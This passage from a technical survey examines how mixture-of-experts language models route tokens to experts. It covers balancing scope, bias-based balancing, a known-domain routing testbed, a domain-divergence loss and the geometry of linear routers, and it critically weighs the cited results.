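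The loss depends on the balancing scope, which is the set of tokens the sums cover. Suppose a layer has four experts, with one active per token, and the batch consists of a sequence of code and an equally long sequence of fiction. A confident router splits the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the fiction evenly between experts 3 and 4. Over the whole batch, every expert has a quarter of the tokens, and the loss is $4\times4\times(\tfrac14)^2=1$. On the code alone, the shares are $\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0$, and the loss is $4\times2\times(\tfrac12)^2=2$. The loss on the fiction alone is also 2. To reach 1 on each sequence, the router has to send a quarter of the code and a quarter of the fiction to every expert, and then no expert can specialise in either.

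A short calculation shows what the narrow scope adds. Let $j$ number the $n$ sets of tokens that training balances separately, and let bars mark averages over these sets. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} E\sum_i f_i^{\,j}P_i^{\,j}=E\sum_i \bar f_i\bar P_i+E\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_j\bigl(f_i^{\,j},P_i^{\,j}\bigr).$$

The first term on the right is the loss for the wide scope. The covariance term is normally positive when experts are busier in some sets than in others, and it accounts for the difference between 1 and 2 in the example. If each set comes from one domain, narrow balancing is therefore equivalent to wide balancing plus a penalty for using experts more in some domains than in others.

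Narrow balancing still allows experts to specialise by word. One expert can take the punctuation and another the nouns in both the code and the fiction, as long as the experts' shares of tokens are even in each sequence. This would produce the pattern in many of the earlier counts, where each domain uses the experts nearly evenly but the experts differ clearly in the words they receive. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, offer this as a partial explanation for the counts in Mixtral and OpenMoE.

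They also explain how narrow balancing became common. Training splits each batch across many processors, each of which handles a few sequences at a time. Widely used training software calculates the loss separately for each of these small portions (micro-batches) and averages the results. A micro-batch often contains text from only one domain, so the loss pushes the router to spread that domain over all experts.

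### Widening the scope

The remedy of Qiu and colleagues is to add up the selection counts from all processors before calculating the loss. This requires the processors to exchange only one number per expert. Where there are too few processors to hold the whole batch at once, a running count collects the selections from successive micro-batches. They compared narrow and wide scopes in models of three sizes:

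| Total parameters | Training tokens | Scope in sequences | Perplexity, narrow scope | Perplexity, wide scope | MMLU accuracy, narrow and wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 or 512 | 8.167 | 8.038 | 41.6%, 43.5% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 or 512 | 7.347 | 7.198 | 49.0%, 49.8% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 or 512 | 5.778 | 5.603 | 60.0%, 60.8% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8, or 128 with running counts | 5.862 | 5.779 | 55.0%, 57.3% |

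Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3.0%. On the smallest model, widening the scope from two to eight sequences helped more than raising the number of active experts from four to six, which requires far more computation.

A wider scope includes more varied text and also more tokens, which makes the estimated shares less noisy. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, equal in size to a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 for the full batch and well below the 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches, so variety explains nearly all of the improvement. Weakening the penalty on ordinary micro-batches helped much less, with the best weight they tried lowering perplexity only to 8.154.

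The timing of the change also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, the final perplexity was 7.383 with a scope of 2 sequences throughout and 7.199 with 512. Switching from narrow to wide after the first 10,000 steps gave 7.283, little more than half of the possible gain. Xue and colleagues had seen routing settle early in OpenMoE, and this result suggests that the early assignments have lasting harmful effects. However, the assignments can still change later. Switching from wide to narrow halfway through raised the final perplexity to 7.373, removing almost all of the benefit.

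Qiu and colleagues then recorded how often tokens from different domains selected each expert. With narrow balancing, most experts had about the same selection rate on English literature. A few had somewhat higher rates on code or mathematics, but none above 15%. With wide balancing, many experts had rates above 20% on mathematics. Chinese law, Chinese literature and other Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, few of which were also among the most frequently selected for code. General English text had fewer experts with high selection rates. The router also chose more decisively, giving higher scores to the experts it selected.

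The experiment shows that much of the overlap between domains comes from the training rule rather than from the text itself. It is weaker evidence that specialising by domain is what improved the predictions. A wide scope removes a constraint on the router, which may change routing in other ways too, for instance by sending more tokens to one expert when a text repeats the same few words. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialisation mainly by selection rates. Like the earlier counts, these rates can support claim 2 but not claim 3.

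Wide balancing slows training because the load can be uneven at any moment, even if it evens out over the batch. Each training step of the 43-billion-parameter model took 5.8% longer. Adding a micro-batch penalty with 1% of the weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, balance the load without a loss. They add a bias $b_i$ to expert $i$'s score $s_i$ and select the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_i+b_i$. After each training batch, they update the bias by

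$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c-c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received, $\bar c$ is the average over experts, and $u$ is a small constant such as 0.001. A busy expert's bias therefore falls until some of its tokens go elsewhere. The bias affects only which experts run. The weights of their outputs still come from the original scores, and no balancing gradient interferes with learning to predict the next token.

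In a model with 1 billion parameters, this method lowered perplexity from 9.56 with a load-balancing loss to 9.50. The busiest expert's load was 4% above the average, compared with 72% with the loss. Results for a model with 3 billion parameters were similar. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of interfering gradients. But they defined the loss over a sequence and updated the bias after a whole batch, so the two methods also differed in scope.

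Later experiments point to scope as the main cause. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares three versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. The validation loss was 2.258 with a balancing loss on each sequence, and 2.253 with either biases or a balancing loss over the whole batch. At 3 billion parameters, it was 2.085 with the per-sequence loss and 2.080 with each of the other two methods. Qiu and colleagues also tested the bias method at narrow scope, where its perplexity was 8.521, clearly worse than the 8.167 of the ordinary balancing loss. At wide scope the two were close, at 8.080 with biases and 8.038 with the balancing loss.

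DeepSeek also compared two models with 16 billion parameters, one trained with a balancing loss and one with biases, by measuring each expert's load relative to an even share on three domains of the Pile's test set. Experts in the model with biases had stronger domain preferences in every layer. That model also predicted the Pile slightly better (0.724 bits per byte versus 0.727), but it did not do better on every benchmark. The balancing loss was set to the same strengths as in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models in the study of standing committees. Some of the overlap that researchers have measured in published models may therefore depend on balancing rules that newer models have relaxed.

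DeepSeek still uses some narrow balancing. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 retains a very weak balancing loss on each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same approach.

### A test with known domains

Nobody knows the best way to assign ordinary text to experts, so a measured preference for domains can't be compared with an ideal one. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for which they could propose an ideal assignment. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages chosen for their different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their standard model has 270 million parameters, 50 million of them active, and a single layer with 32 experts. Four experts run on each token, so each language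 can have its own group of four.

Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, occur in every language, so the researchers at Amazon trained a small classifier to guess the language from a single token alone. It was right 79% of the time. They ranked tokens by the classifier's confidence. A reference router then sent the most language-specific tokens to their language's four experts and left the model's own router free to place the others.

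Validation loss was worst when the reference router sent every token to the experts for its language. Routers that learned the whole assignment did better, but Falke and colleagues got the lowest loss by forcing only the most language-specific tokens, about half of the total. Specialising by domain can therefore improve a model, but only for tokens that are specific to their domain. The strict version of claim 2, in which each domain is handled only by its own experts, makes the model worse even on data that seem well suited to it.

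Falke and colleagues then varied the load balancing and measured two properties of each learned router. Routing purity covers only the language-specific tokens. If $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $f_i^d$ the fraction that it receives from domain $d$, then

$$\text{purity}=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i},\qquad \text{utilisation}=\sum_{i=1}^{E}\min\Bigl(f_i,\frac1E\Bigr).$$

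An expert that gets 70% of its language-specific tokens from Thai text contributes 0.7 to the average purity. With eight domains, purity lies between 0.125 and 1. Expert utilisation is 1 when all 32 experts receive the same number of tokens, and would be 0.5 if 16 of them shared all the tokens equally. Both measures are useful because a router might reach high purity while leaving many experts almost unused.

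The tests covered 98 configurations, with four balancing methods, scopes from 1 to 64 sequences and a range of penalty strengths. At a scope of one sequence, a weaker penalty increased purity but lowered utilisation correspondingly. At wider scopes, both could be high. The choice of method mattered much less than the scope, and all four methods worked well when the scope was wide enough, which agrees with the results from DeepSeek and from Qiu and colleagues.

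Many systems limit how many tokens an expert can process at once and let excess tokens skip the experts. Under strict limits, the best models were those with strong balancing over a narrow scope, because the harm from skipped tokens outweighed the gain from specialisation. Developers who used such limits therefore had a good reason to balance narrowly, even though it suppressed domain experts.

The languages in this experiment have largely separate vocabularies, so the result, like OpenMoE's separation of languages, can't show whether experts specialise by domain or by word. It also gives little evidence about subjects such as law and medicine, which share most of their words. Falke and colleagues chose the half-and-half split because it gave the lowest loss, and the reference router received language labels that ordinary training does not supply. Part of that router's advantage may come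 from stability, since the forced tokens had the same group of experts from the first step. Roller and colleagues suggested that fixed tables have this advantage because their experts don't have to learn while their share of the tokens keeps changing.

The standard model also has only one layer, so it can't represent differences between layers. In an eight-layer version with experts in four layers, purity was low in the first expert layer, but in the last it was higher than in any of the one-layer models. Separation by word in the translation model described earlier showed the opposite trend.

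It is also unclear how much purity matters on ordinary text. Across the 98 configurations, a combined measure of purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss, so models that scored higher on it tended to predict text better. When Falke and colleagues trained the same configurations on Dolma3, a public mixture of training data, the correlation with that mixture's validation loss was only −0.28. They attribute the weaker correlation to noisy measurements in small models and to the uneven composition of normal data. But the correlation would also be weaker if separating domains were less useful for text that doesn't fall into eight distinct groups of equal size.

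Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many as in the standard test, on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3. They compared scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in every case, but a wider scope lowered the loss on all validation sets. The loss fell more on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics, where domain experts would be expected to help most, than on general web pages. The results confirm the effect of scope but not the ideal assignment, because purity and the reference router require known domains.

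### A loss that separates domains

Wide balancing permits domain experts without requiring them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, instead add a loss that rewards them. For every domain in a batch, they average the router's probabilities over all its tokens, which gives a distribution $\bar p_j$ over the experts. For $M$ domains, the extra loss is

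$$L_{\text{div}}=-\frac{1}{\binom M2}\sum_{j<l}\log\bigl(\mathrm{JSD}(\bar p_j,\bar p_l)+\epsilon\bigr),$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The loss falls as the domains' average routing moves apart. Training still includes an ordinary load-balancing loss.

The two losses are compatible because routing can vary both between domains and within them. Li and colleagues prove that the total variation, measured as average divergence from the overall mean, is the sum of these two parts. In the earlier example with four experts, the confident router has a total of 2 bits. One bit comes from the difference between code and fiction, and the other from differences between tokens within each. If every sequence has to use all four experts equally, a confident router still has 2 bits, but both come from variation within domains.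 The new loss shifts variation the other way, from within domains to between them.

The loss acts only on averages, so it doesn't force every token to follow its domain. A comma in a maths text can still go to the same expert as a comma in a news article, as long as the two domains differ enough overall. This may be why the loss helped, while the strictest rule in the language test did harm.

Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. They tried two sets of labels, one with these three sources and one with 49 topics. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

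| Total parameters | Standard training | 3 domain labels | 49 domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13% | 33.98% | 34.91% |
| 8 billion | 35.10% | 35.54% | 35.77% |
| 15 billion | 35.59% | 36.34% | 36.65% |

Topics worked better than sources at all three sizes, which suggests that finer distinctions are useful. But the gains are small and come mostly from two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. In the largest model, these account for two-thirds of the improvement with 49 labels, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed, at 33.24% and 33.21%. The ARC-Challenge scores of 29.83% and 33.56% correspond to 88 and 99 correct answers out of 295, so a few questions have a large effect on the average. The lower next-token loss that Li and colleagues report is probably better evidence than the benchmark scores.

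The main comparison leaves out a model that deliberately balances expert load over larger portions of text. If the standard model balanced load over small portions, the new loss may partly have undone the harm this caused. Training models with wider balancing, with the new loss, and with both would show whether domain labels add anything once the router can separate domains without them.

### Rerouting tokens in finished models

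The experiments so far changed what the experts learned. Li and colleagues also tested whether trained experts were interchangeable. They shuffled the rows of the router's weight matrix in one layer, so that each expert received the tokens meant for another. This comes closer to testing claim 3 than any count does.

Shuffling raised perplexity in every layer, even in the model with standard training, so that model's experts were not copies of one another either. The increase was largest in a few layers, where it was mostly greater for models trained with the divergence loss. With 49 labels, the increase in the fifth layer was far larger than in the other models. But shuffling changes which kinds of words an expert receives as well as which subjects, and an expert for punctuation that receives nouns may fail as badly as an expert for mathematics that receives fiction. The test therefore shows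 that experts compute different things, but it does not show that their functions are specific to domains.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tests whether the router selects the best experts. For individual tokens in correct solutions to reasoning problems, it samples alternative sets of experts that use the same amount of computation and compares the probability the model gives to the next token with each set. The four models tested include OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router chose well where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard problems, better sets always existed, but the router's preferences were a poor guide to which experts would do better.

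That last finding is less surprising than it sounds, because with enough samples some set of experts will usually happen to favour the correct token, and the analysis identifies that set using the correct answer, which the router doesn't have. More persuasively, a further experiment found that retraining only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed how often Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b solved competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. At least part of the weakness therefore came from how tokens were assigned to experts. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because the next-token error reflects only the experts that ran, and load balancing depends only on how many tokens each expert receives in total.

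## How the router divides the space of hidden states

In most current MoE models, the router is linear. It compares each hidden state with one learned vector per expert, which limits the possible shapes of the experts' regions, whatever the training data. Part of claim 2 of the classic view, that the router gives each region its own experts, therefore follows mathematically from the router's linear form.

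### Cones and their overlaps

Let $r_i$ be the router's vector for expert $i$, so that the expert's score for a hidden state $h$ is $r_i\cdot h$. With one active expert per token, expert $i$ receives $h$ if no other expert has a higher score:

$$(r_i-r_j)\cdot h\ge 0\quad\text{for every }j.$$

If a hidden state meets these conditions, so does every positive multiple of it, and so does every point on the line segment between it and any other hidden state that meets them. Each region is therefore a convex cone, as *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* points out. When several experts are active at once, the region where a given expert is active is a union of such cones and is not necessarily convex.

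For example, three experts might have router vectors of equal length that lie in a plane and point at 0°, 120° and 240°. For a given hidden state, each expert's score then depends on the angle between its vector and the hidden state, so the expert whose vector is closest in angle has the highest score.

| Direction of the hidden state | One active expert | Two active experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 60° | 1 | 1 and 2 |
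| 60° to 120° | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 120° to 180° | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 180° to 240° | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 240° to 300° | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 300° to 360° | 1 | 1 and 3 |

With one active expert, each expert has an exclusive sector of 120°. With two, the router sends each token to every expert except the one whose vector is farthest away, so each expert covers 240° and shares 120° with each of the others. Expert 1 then receives hidden states of length 1 at 110° and 250°, but not the point halfway between them, which lies at 180°.

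In *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe the same case in general form and prove that suitable router weights can give every possible set of $k$ experts its own region. For 8 experts out of 64, that would be about 4.4 billion regions. Real text may reach far fewer of them. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts, while it wrote 851 versions of a sorting function. In layer 14, 39% of expert pairs never ran together on any of about 244,000 tokens, although more varied text would probably have used more pairs.

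A region that isn't convex is still in one piece if the router vectors have equal length. Moving a hidden state in the direction of $r_i$ then raises expert $i$'s score faster than any other, because $r_i\cdot r_i$ is larger than $r_j\cdot r_i$. A token routed to expert $i$ therefore stays with that expert however far its hidden state moves in this direction. All such paths end in the cone where expert $i$ ranks first, and since this cone is convex, it connects them. If training adds balancing biases to the raw scores, a top-1 region remains convex but is no longer a cone, so routing depends on the length of a hidden state as well as its direction.

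Experts behind a linear router are thus always local in the space of hidden states. This is true even if the router's weights are random, so locality is not evidence that training has found natural groups of text. Locality is also not essential for good results, since the random token table of Roller and colleagues scattered each expert's tokens and still did better than a learned router in the main comparison. Training determines where the boundaries between experts run, and they may separate subjects or cut through them.

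### Directions that affect the choice

Much of a hidden state does not affect which experts run. Only the differences between router vectors affect the choice, and $E$ vectors have at most $E-1$ independent differences. In a model with 64 experts and hidden states of 1,024 dimensions, at least 961 dimensions are therefore irrelevant to the choice.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, used this fact to split hidden states into a part that affects the router and a part that can't. They examined six models on about 2 million tokens. Simple classifiers could recover a token's language, identity and position mainly from the part that can't affect the router, particularly in the middle layers. In gpt-oss-20b, they also grouped tokens by each part, using clusters across layers 8 to 16. Samples of ten tokens from one group contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average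 when the grouping used the part that affects the router, and 1.1 when it used the other part. For example, "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning had the same top-ranked expert in all of these layers.

This agrees with the weak link between token identity and routing that Lasy and colleagues found in the middle of gpt-oss-20b. Routing can still contain a lot of information about words. Nuriyev and Kulp, whom Hayashi and colleagues cite, reconstructed 91.2% of input tokens from expert selections alone, presumably because a combination of many selections is much more specific than any one of them.

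The relevant directions also change with depth. Ye and colleagues predicted the next layer's top expert with only about 35% accuracy from the part of the hidden state that affects the current router, compared with 65–75% from the rest. They say the first part contains almost no information about the next layer, but 35% is well above the 1–3% expected from random guessing among 32 to 128 experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) found a clearer connection between layers in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. After they rotated the relevant directions of all layers into a common coordinate system, one linear rule for the whole model predicted 39–71% of the variance in the next layer, depending on the model. Successive layers therefore divide the tokens in different but related ways.

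### Similar hidden states and similar scores

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that the linear router explains why experts appear to specialise. Their Proposition 1 concerns two hidden states $h$ and $h'$. Let $P$ be the router's weight matrix and $\Pi$ the projection onto the main directions of the data, those along which hidden states have the largest components. Then

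$$\lVert Ph-Ph'\rVert\le\lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(h-h')\rVert+\lVert P(I-\Pi)(h-h')\rVert.$$

The proof writes the difference between two hidden states as the sum of a part along the main directions and a remainder. The router multiplies the length of the first part by at most $\lVert P\Pi\rVert$. If the remainder is negligible, hidden states that are close along the main directions must therefore have similar scores.

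The inequality sets only an upper limit, so very different hidden states can also have similar scores. Suppose the plane in the example above is part of a three-dimensional space and the third coordinate of every router vector is zero. Two hidden states can then differ by any amount in the third coordinate and still go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the proposition supports only the claim that it is sufficient.

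They tested the relationship in the middle layer of each of five models, using 16 web texts, and plotted the distance between the hidden states of every pair of tokens against the distance between their scores. The points form a triangle. Pairs with nearly identical hidden states have nearly identical scores, while pairs with distant hidden states have scores that range from similar to very different. The narrow corner of the triangle had to appear, because the inequality holds for every matrix, trained or not. The wide side is more informative because it shows that trained routers give similar scores to many dissimilar tokens.

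Hidden states with similar router scores can still be sent to different experts. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. If the router selects two experts and the scores are 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, changes below 0.05 can't alter the selection. But lowering the second score by 0.06 and raising the third by the same amount replaces the second expert with the third.

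Directions that account for little of the distance between hidden states can therefore have a large effect on routing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that 1,200 of the 2,048 directions accounted for nearly all of this distance. When they discarded the other directions in a similar test, more than 40% of tokens had a different expert in sixth place, although some of these changes may only have reordered the selected experts. The top-ranked expert changed much less often. Labzin and colleagues compared the main directions of the data with an equal number of directions taken from the router. The main directions recovered 67% of the selected experts in a version of OLMoE and 41% in Phi-tiny-MoE, while the router's directions recovered about 99% or more in both. Overall similarity between hidden states is thus an imperfect guide to routing, which depends on similarity in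 the few directions that affect the router.

### A direction that all tokens share

Proposition 2 is about load balancing. Hidden states in the same layer often have a large component in common. If this component favoured some experts over others, it would do so for every token, and the load would become uneven. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each of $N$ hidden states as $h_n=\mu+\xi_n$, where $\mu$ is the shared direction and the individual parts $\xi_n$ average to zero. They then consider a simplified balancing loss,

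$$L=\Bigl\lVert\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}(Ph_n)-\frac1E\mathbf 1\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

which is zero when all experts have the same average probability. If all scores are close to zero, the softmax is nearly linear. An expert's probability is then about $1/E$ plus $1/E$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. The individual parts cancel out over the $N$ tokens, which leaves

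$$L\approx\frac1{E^2}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\bigl(r_i\cdot\mu-\overline{r\cdot\mu}\bigr)^2,$$

where the bar marks the average over experts. The loss is lowest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score and so has no effect on the selection.

The proof assumes small scores, meaning that the router barely prefers one expert to another. With larger scores, balancing the load can require the router to use the shared direction. Suppose there are two experts, and the individual parts favour expert 1 by 3 points for a quarter of the tokens and expert 2 by 1 point for the rest. These preferences average to zero, but expert 1's average probability is only 0.44. To balance the load, the shared direction has to favour expert 1 by about 0.36 points. The proof also leaves out the next-token error, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect real routers to weaken the shared direction rather than ignore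 it.

They suggest that the proposition may explain why balancing over small portions of text suppresses domain experts, since each portion has its own shared direction. Within a portion of code, whatever distinguishes code from other text is part of $\mu$. If balancing applies to code and fiction separately, the router has to ignore the average hidden state of each, and therefore the difference between them. Balancing over both together requires it to ignore only their joint average.

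Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked the effect in real models by comparing gpt-oss-20b, trained with a balancing loss, with Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without one. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router scores did not, and the router responded less to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base showed no sign of this. But its developers had also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, shares an architecture but also differs in balancing method and optimiser.

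In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens. One used a balancing loss, together with a small penalty on large scores, and the other used biases. With the loss, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in the first, middle and last layers. With biases, it was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13. According to Ahrac and colleagues, the similarity is higher with the loss because the loss changes every expert's router vector on every token, in proportion to that token's hidden state, so all the vectors can pick up the same average component. The next-token error changes only the vectors of the selected experts.

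This is compatible with Proposition 2, because a direction that every router vector contains in equal amount makes the vectors more similar without affecting the selection. In the plane example, the cosine between any two router vectors is −0.5. Giving all three a third coordinate of 1.75 raises it to 0.63 without changing any assignment, because all three scores for a given hidden state shift by the same amount. Cosine similarity alone therefore can't establish Ahrac and colleagues' conclusion that the balancing loss erodes the differences between experts. Training perplexity was only slightly higher with the loss (15.09) than with biases (15.01).

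### The same word in different contexts

To show that context changes how a word is routed, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick placed "apple" in an everyday sentence and in one about code. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the two occurrences used mostly the same experts, but the overlap fell in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in an everyday and a medical context gave a similar result. OpenMoE's routing had been reported to be independent of context. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, but they did not test that explanation.

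We can't tell from two examples how large the effect is, but Hayashi and colleagues measured it on many more tokens. They matched up programs their model had written and compared the experts it used at corresponding positions. In the table, programs count as equivalent if they compiled to identical machine instructions. The values are Jaccard similarities, and the value expected by chance is 0.016.

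| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 34 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Two occurrences of a token in different programs shared six or seven of their eight experts in the first layer, but only about five in layer 20. Different tokens shared more experts towards the middle of the model, up to three. All the programs were responses to the same short prompt, so occurrences of a token in unrelated texts would probably share even fewer experts. OpenMoE's account is a fair approximation for the first layer of this model but a poor one for the middle layers.

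When context changes how a token is routed, the change often reflects what the token does in its sentence. Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something, and colons in clock times followed visibly different sequences of experts. The word-sense tests of Olson and colleagues also support this pattern. An earlier version of their study, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, also reports that "Wait", "probably" and "attempt" used many of the same experts in layer 7 of DeepSeek-R1 when the model was expressing doubt. This evidence is weaker because some of these experts also received many occurrences of "reactor" and "microscope", the objects the model was reasoning about.

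### Different solutions to one problem

If experts specialised in mathematical content, the router should send two solutions to the same problem to much the same experts, even if different models wrote them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this on solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition. Expert numbers don't correspond across models, so the comparison makes sense only if the same MoE model processes both texts. The paper reports averages over three such models.

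Each solution was represented by the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80% of all selections, and the groups were compared using Jaccard similarity. Solutions to the same problem by different models had a similarity of about 60%. This was no higher than the similarity between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the similarity between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem.

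The 60% similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how large the groups were. Two random groups that each contain a fraction $q$ of all experts have an expected similarity of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 60% if they contain three-quarters of the experts and 33% if they contain half. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because it shows that who wrote a solution affects expert use about as much as which problem it solves. Models have characteristic phrases, formats and ways of checking their work, all of which change the hidden states.

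All 30 problems come from one field, so the test can't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. The problem also mattered, as one model's routing was more alike across repeated solutions to the same problem than across solutions to different problems. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of this kind in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*. They generated 64 solutions to each problem and compared the experts that ran just before a Qwen model produced the marker that ends its answer. For ten problems, fewer than 5% of the nearest neighbours in routing belonged to a different problem. The next token was the same every time, so it can't explain the separation, although the words before it may have contributed.

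### Prompts that use the same experts

A model can also use the same experts for unrelated texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. While processing these prompts, the model used nearly the same set of experts for both in its late layers. As it generated its answer to the question, the experts it used diverged from those it had used for the passage.

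They then tested whether the unused experts mattered. In the last layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model had used most on a single hand-written paragraph. Doing this in up to two layers raised the next-token error by less than 10% on prompts from four subject areas. When the text also included answers, the error rose substantially, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them. A developer who tested only prompts would wrongly conclude that most of these experts were dispensable.

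They propose that this happens because gpt-oss-20b starts its answers in much the same way, with a fixed marker and then words such as "We need to", and late hidden states already reflect this opening. But the model predicts the first token of the answer only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the collapse affects the whole prompt. Another possible factor is that the last layer's output for earlier prompt tokens doesn't affect the answer, because no later layer passes it on. If the final stages of training counted errors only on answers, as is common, nothing would have kept the routing of these tokens varied.

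Either way, the collapse is not a general property of MoE models. Removing the special formatting around the prompt reduced it, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not produce long reasoning before it answers, showed no comparable collapse. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick could induce it in models without long reasoning by repeating each text up to 12 times, which strengthened the direction shared by the text's hidden states.

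They also conclude that expert use during the prompt does not reliably predict expert use during the answer. Their evidence comes from pairs of requests to another model, Ling-mini. Expert use was nearly the same for both requests in a pair until generation began, and then sometimes diverged sharply. However, the two requests may have shared much of their wording, since they asked for different concepts in the same style, for the same concept in different styles, or for a problem to be solved in different languages.

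Over a wide range of requests, the prompt is quite informative about which experts will run during the answer. *ELDR* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each expert in each layer ran during the prompt and during the answer, using 1,000 requests for each of six combinations of model and data, including gpt-oss-120b. The correlation between prompt and answer averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 when the researchers paired a prompt with the answer to another request. These correlations combine all layers, so a collapse in the last two would hardly affect them. The failure that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe is real, but it seems to be limited to certain layers and prompt formats.

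### Geometry and subject matter

Routing can reflect both geometry and domain expertise, though the subtitle of their paper contrasts the two, saying that routing reflects geometry, "not necessarily domain expertise". If the hidden states of every legal text lay in one cone and those of every recipe in another, a linear router could send each subject to its own expert while responding only to geometry. Specialisation by subject therefore depends on how far the geometry of the hidden states reflects subject matter.

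The router's division of hidden states partly follows the domain of the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones in the middle layer of five models. Texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts, and two texts from the same collection tended to have more similar hidden states than two from different collections. They regard this as a straightforward explanation of why earlier studies found domain specialists. Choi and colleagues found a practical benefit in processing requests from one domain together, such as code or medicine. Each step of generation used 17–21% fewer distinct experts than with mixed requests, which shows that domains differ in the experts they use but still share many of them.

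*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* offers stronger support for its conclusion that we cannot assume the geometry of hidden states follows human categories. Style, prompt format and the words the model is about to produce also shape hidden states, sometimes more than the text's subject does.

The paper also treats specialisation as a property of the hidden states rather than of the routing architecture, but training makes the two hard to separate. The layers below a router can adapt to it, which may be why a fixed random projection of the hidden state worked well as a router in *Self-Routing*. The experts adapt as well. Ahrac and colleagues show that when a token goes to an expert, the next-token error changes both the expert's router vector and its input weights along the direction of the token's hidden state, so both accumulate traces of the tokens the expert has received.

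If so, a router vector should resemble a summary of its expert's tokens. Ahrac and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned router vectors with running averages of the hidden states sent to each expert. The averages gave a perplexity of 15.40, only 2.6% above the 15.01 of the learned router with biases. This result doesn't require the hidden states to form separate clusters, because assigning points to the nearest average also works on evenly spread data. The gap was largest on the rarest tenth of the predicted tokens, where the next-token error was 0.061 nats higher than with the learned router. It was also larger for tokens near a boundary (0.044 nats) than for those farthest from any boundary (0.016 nats).

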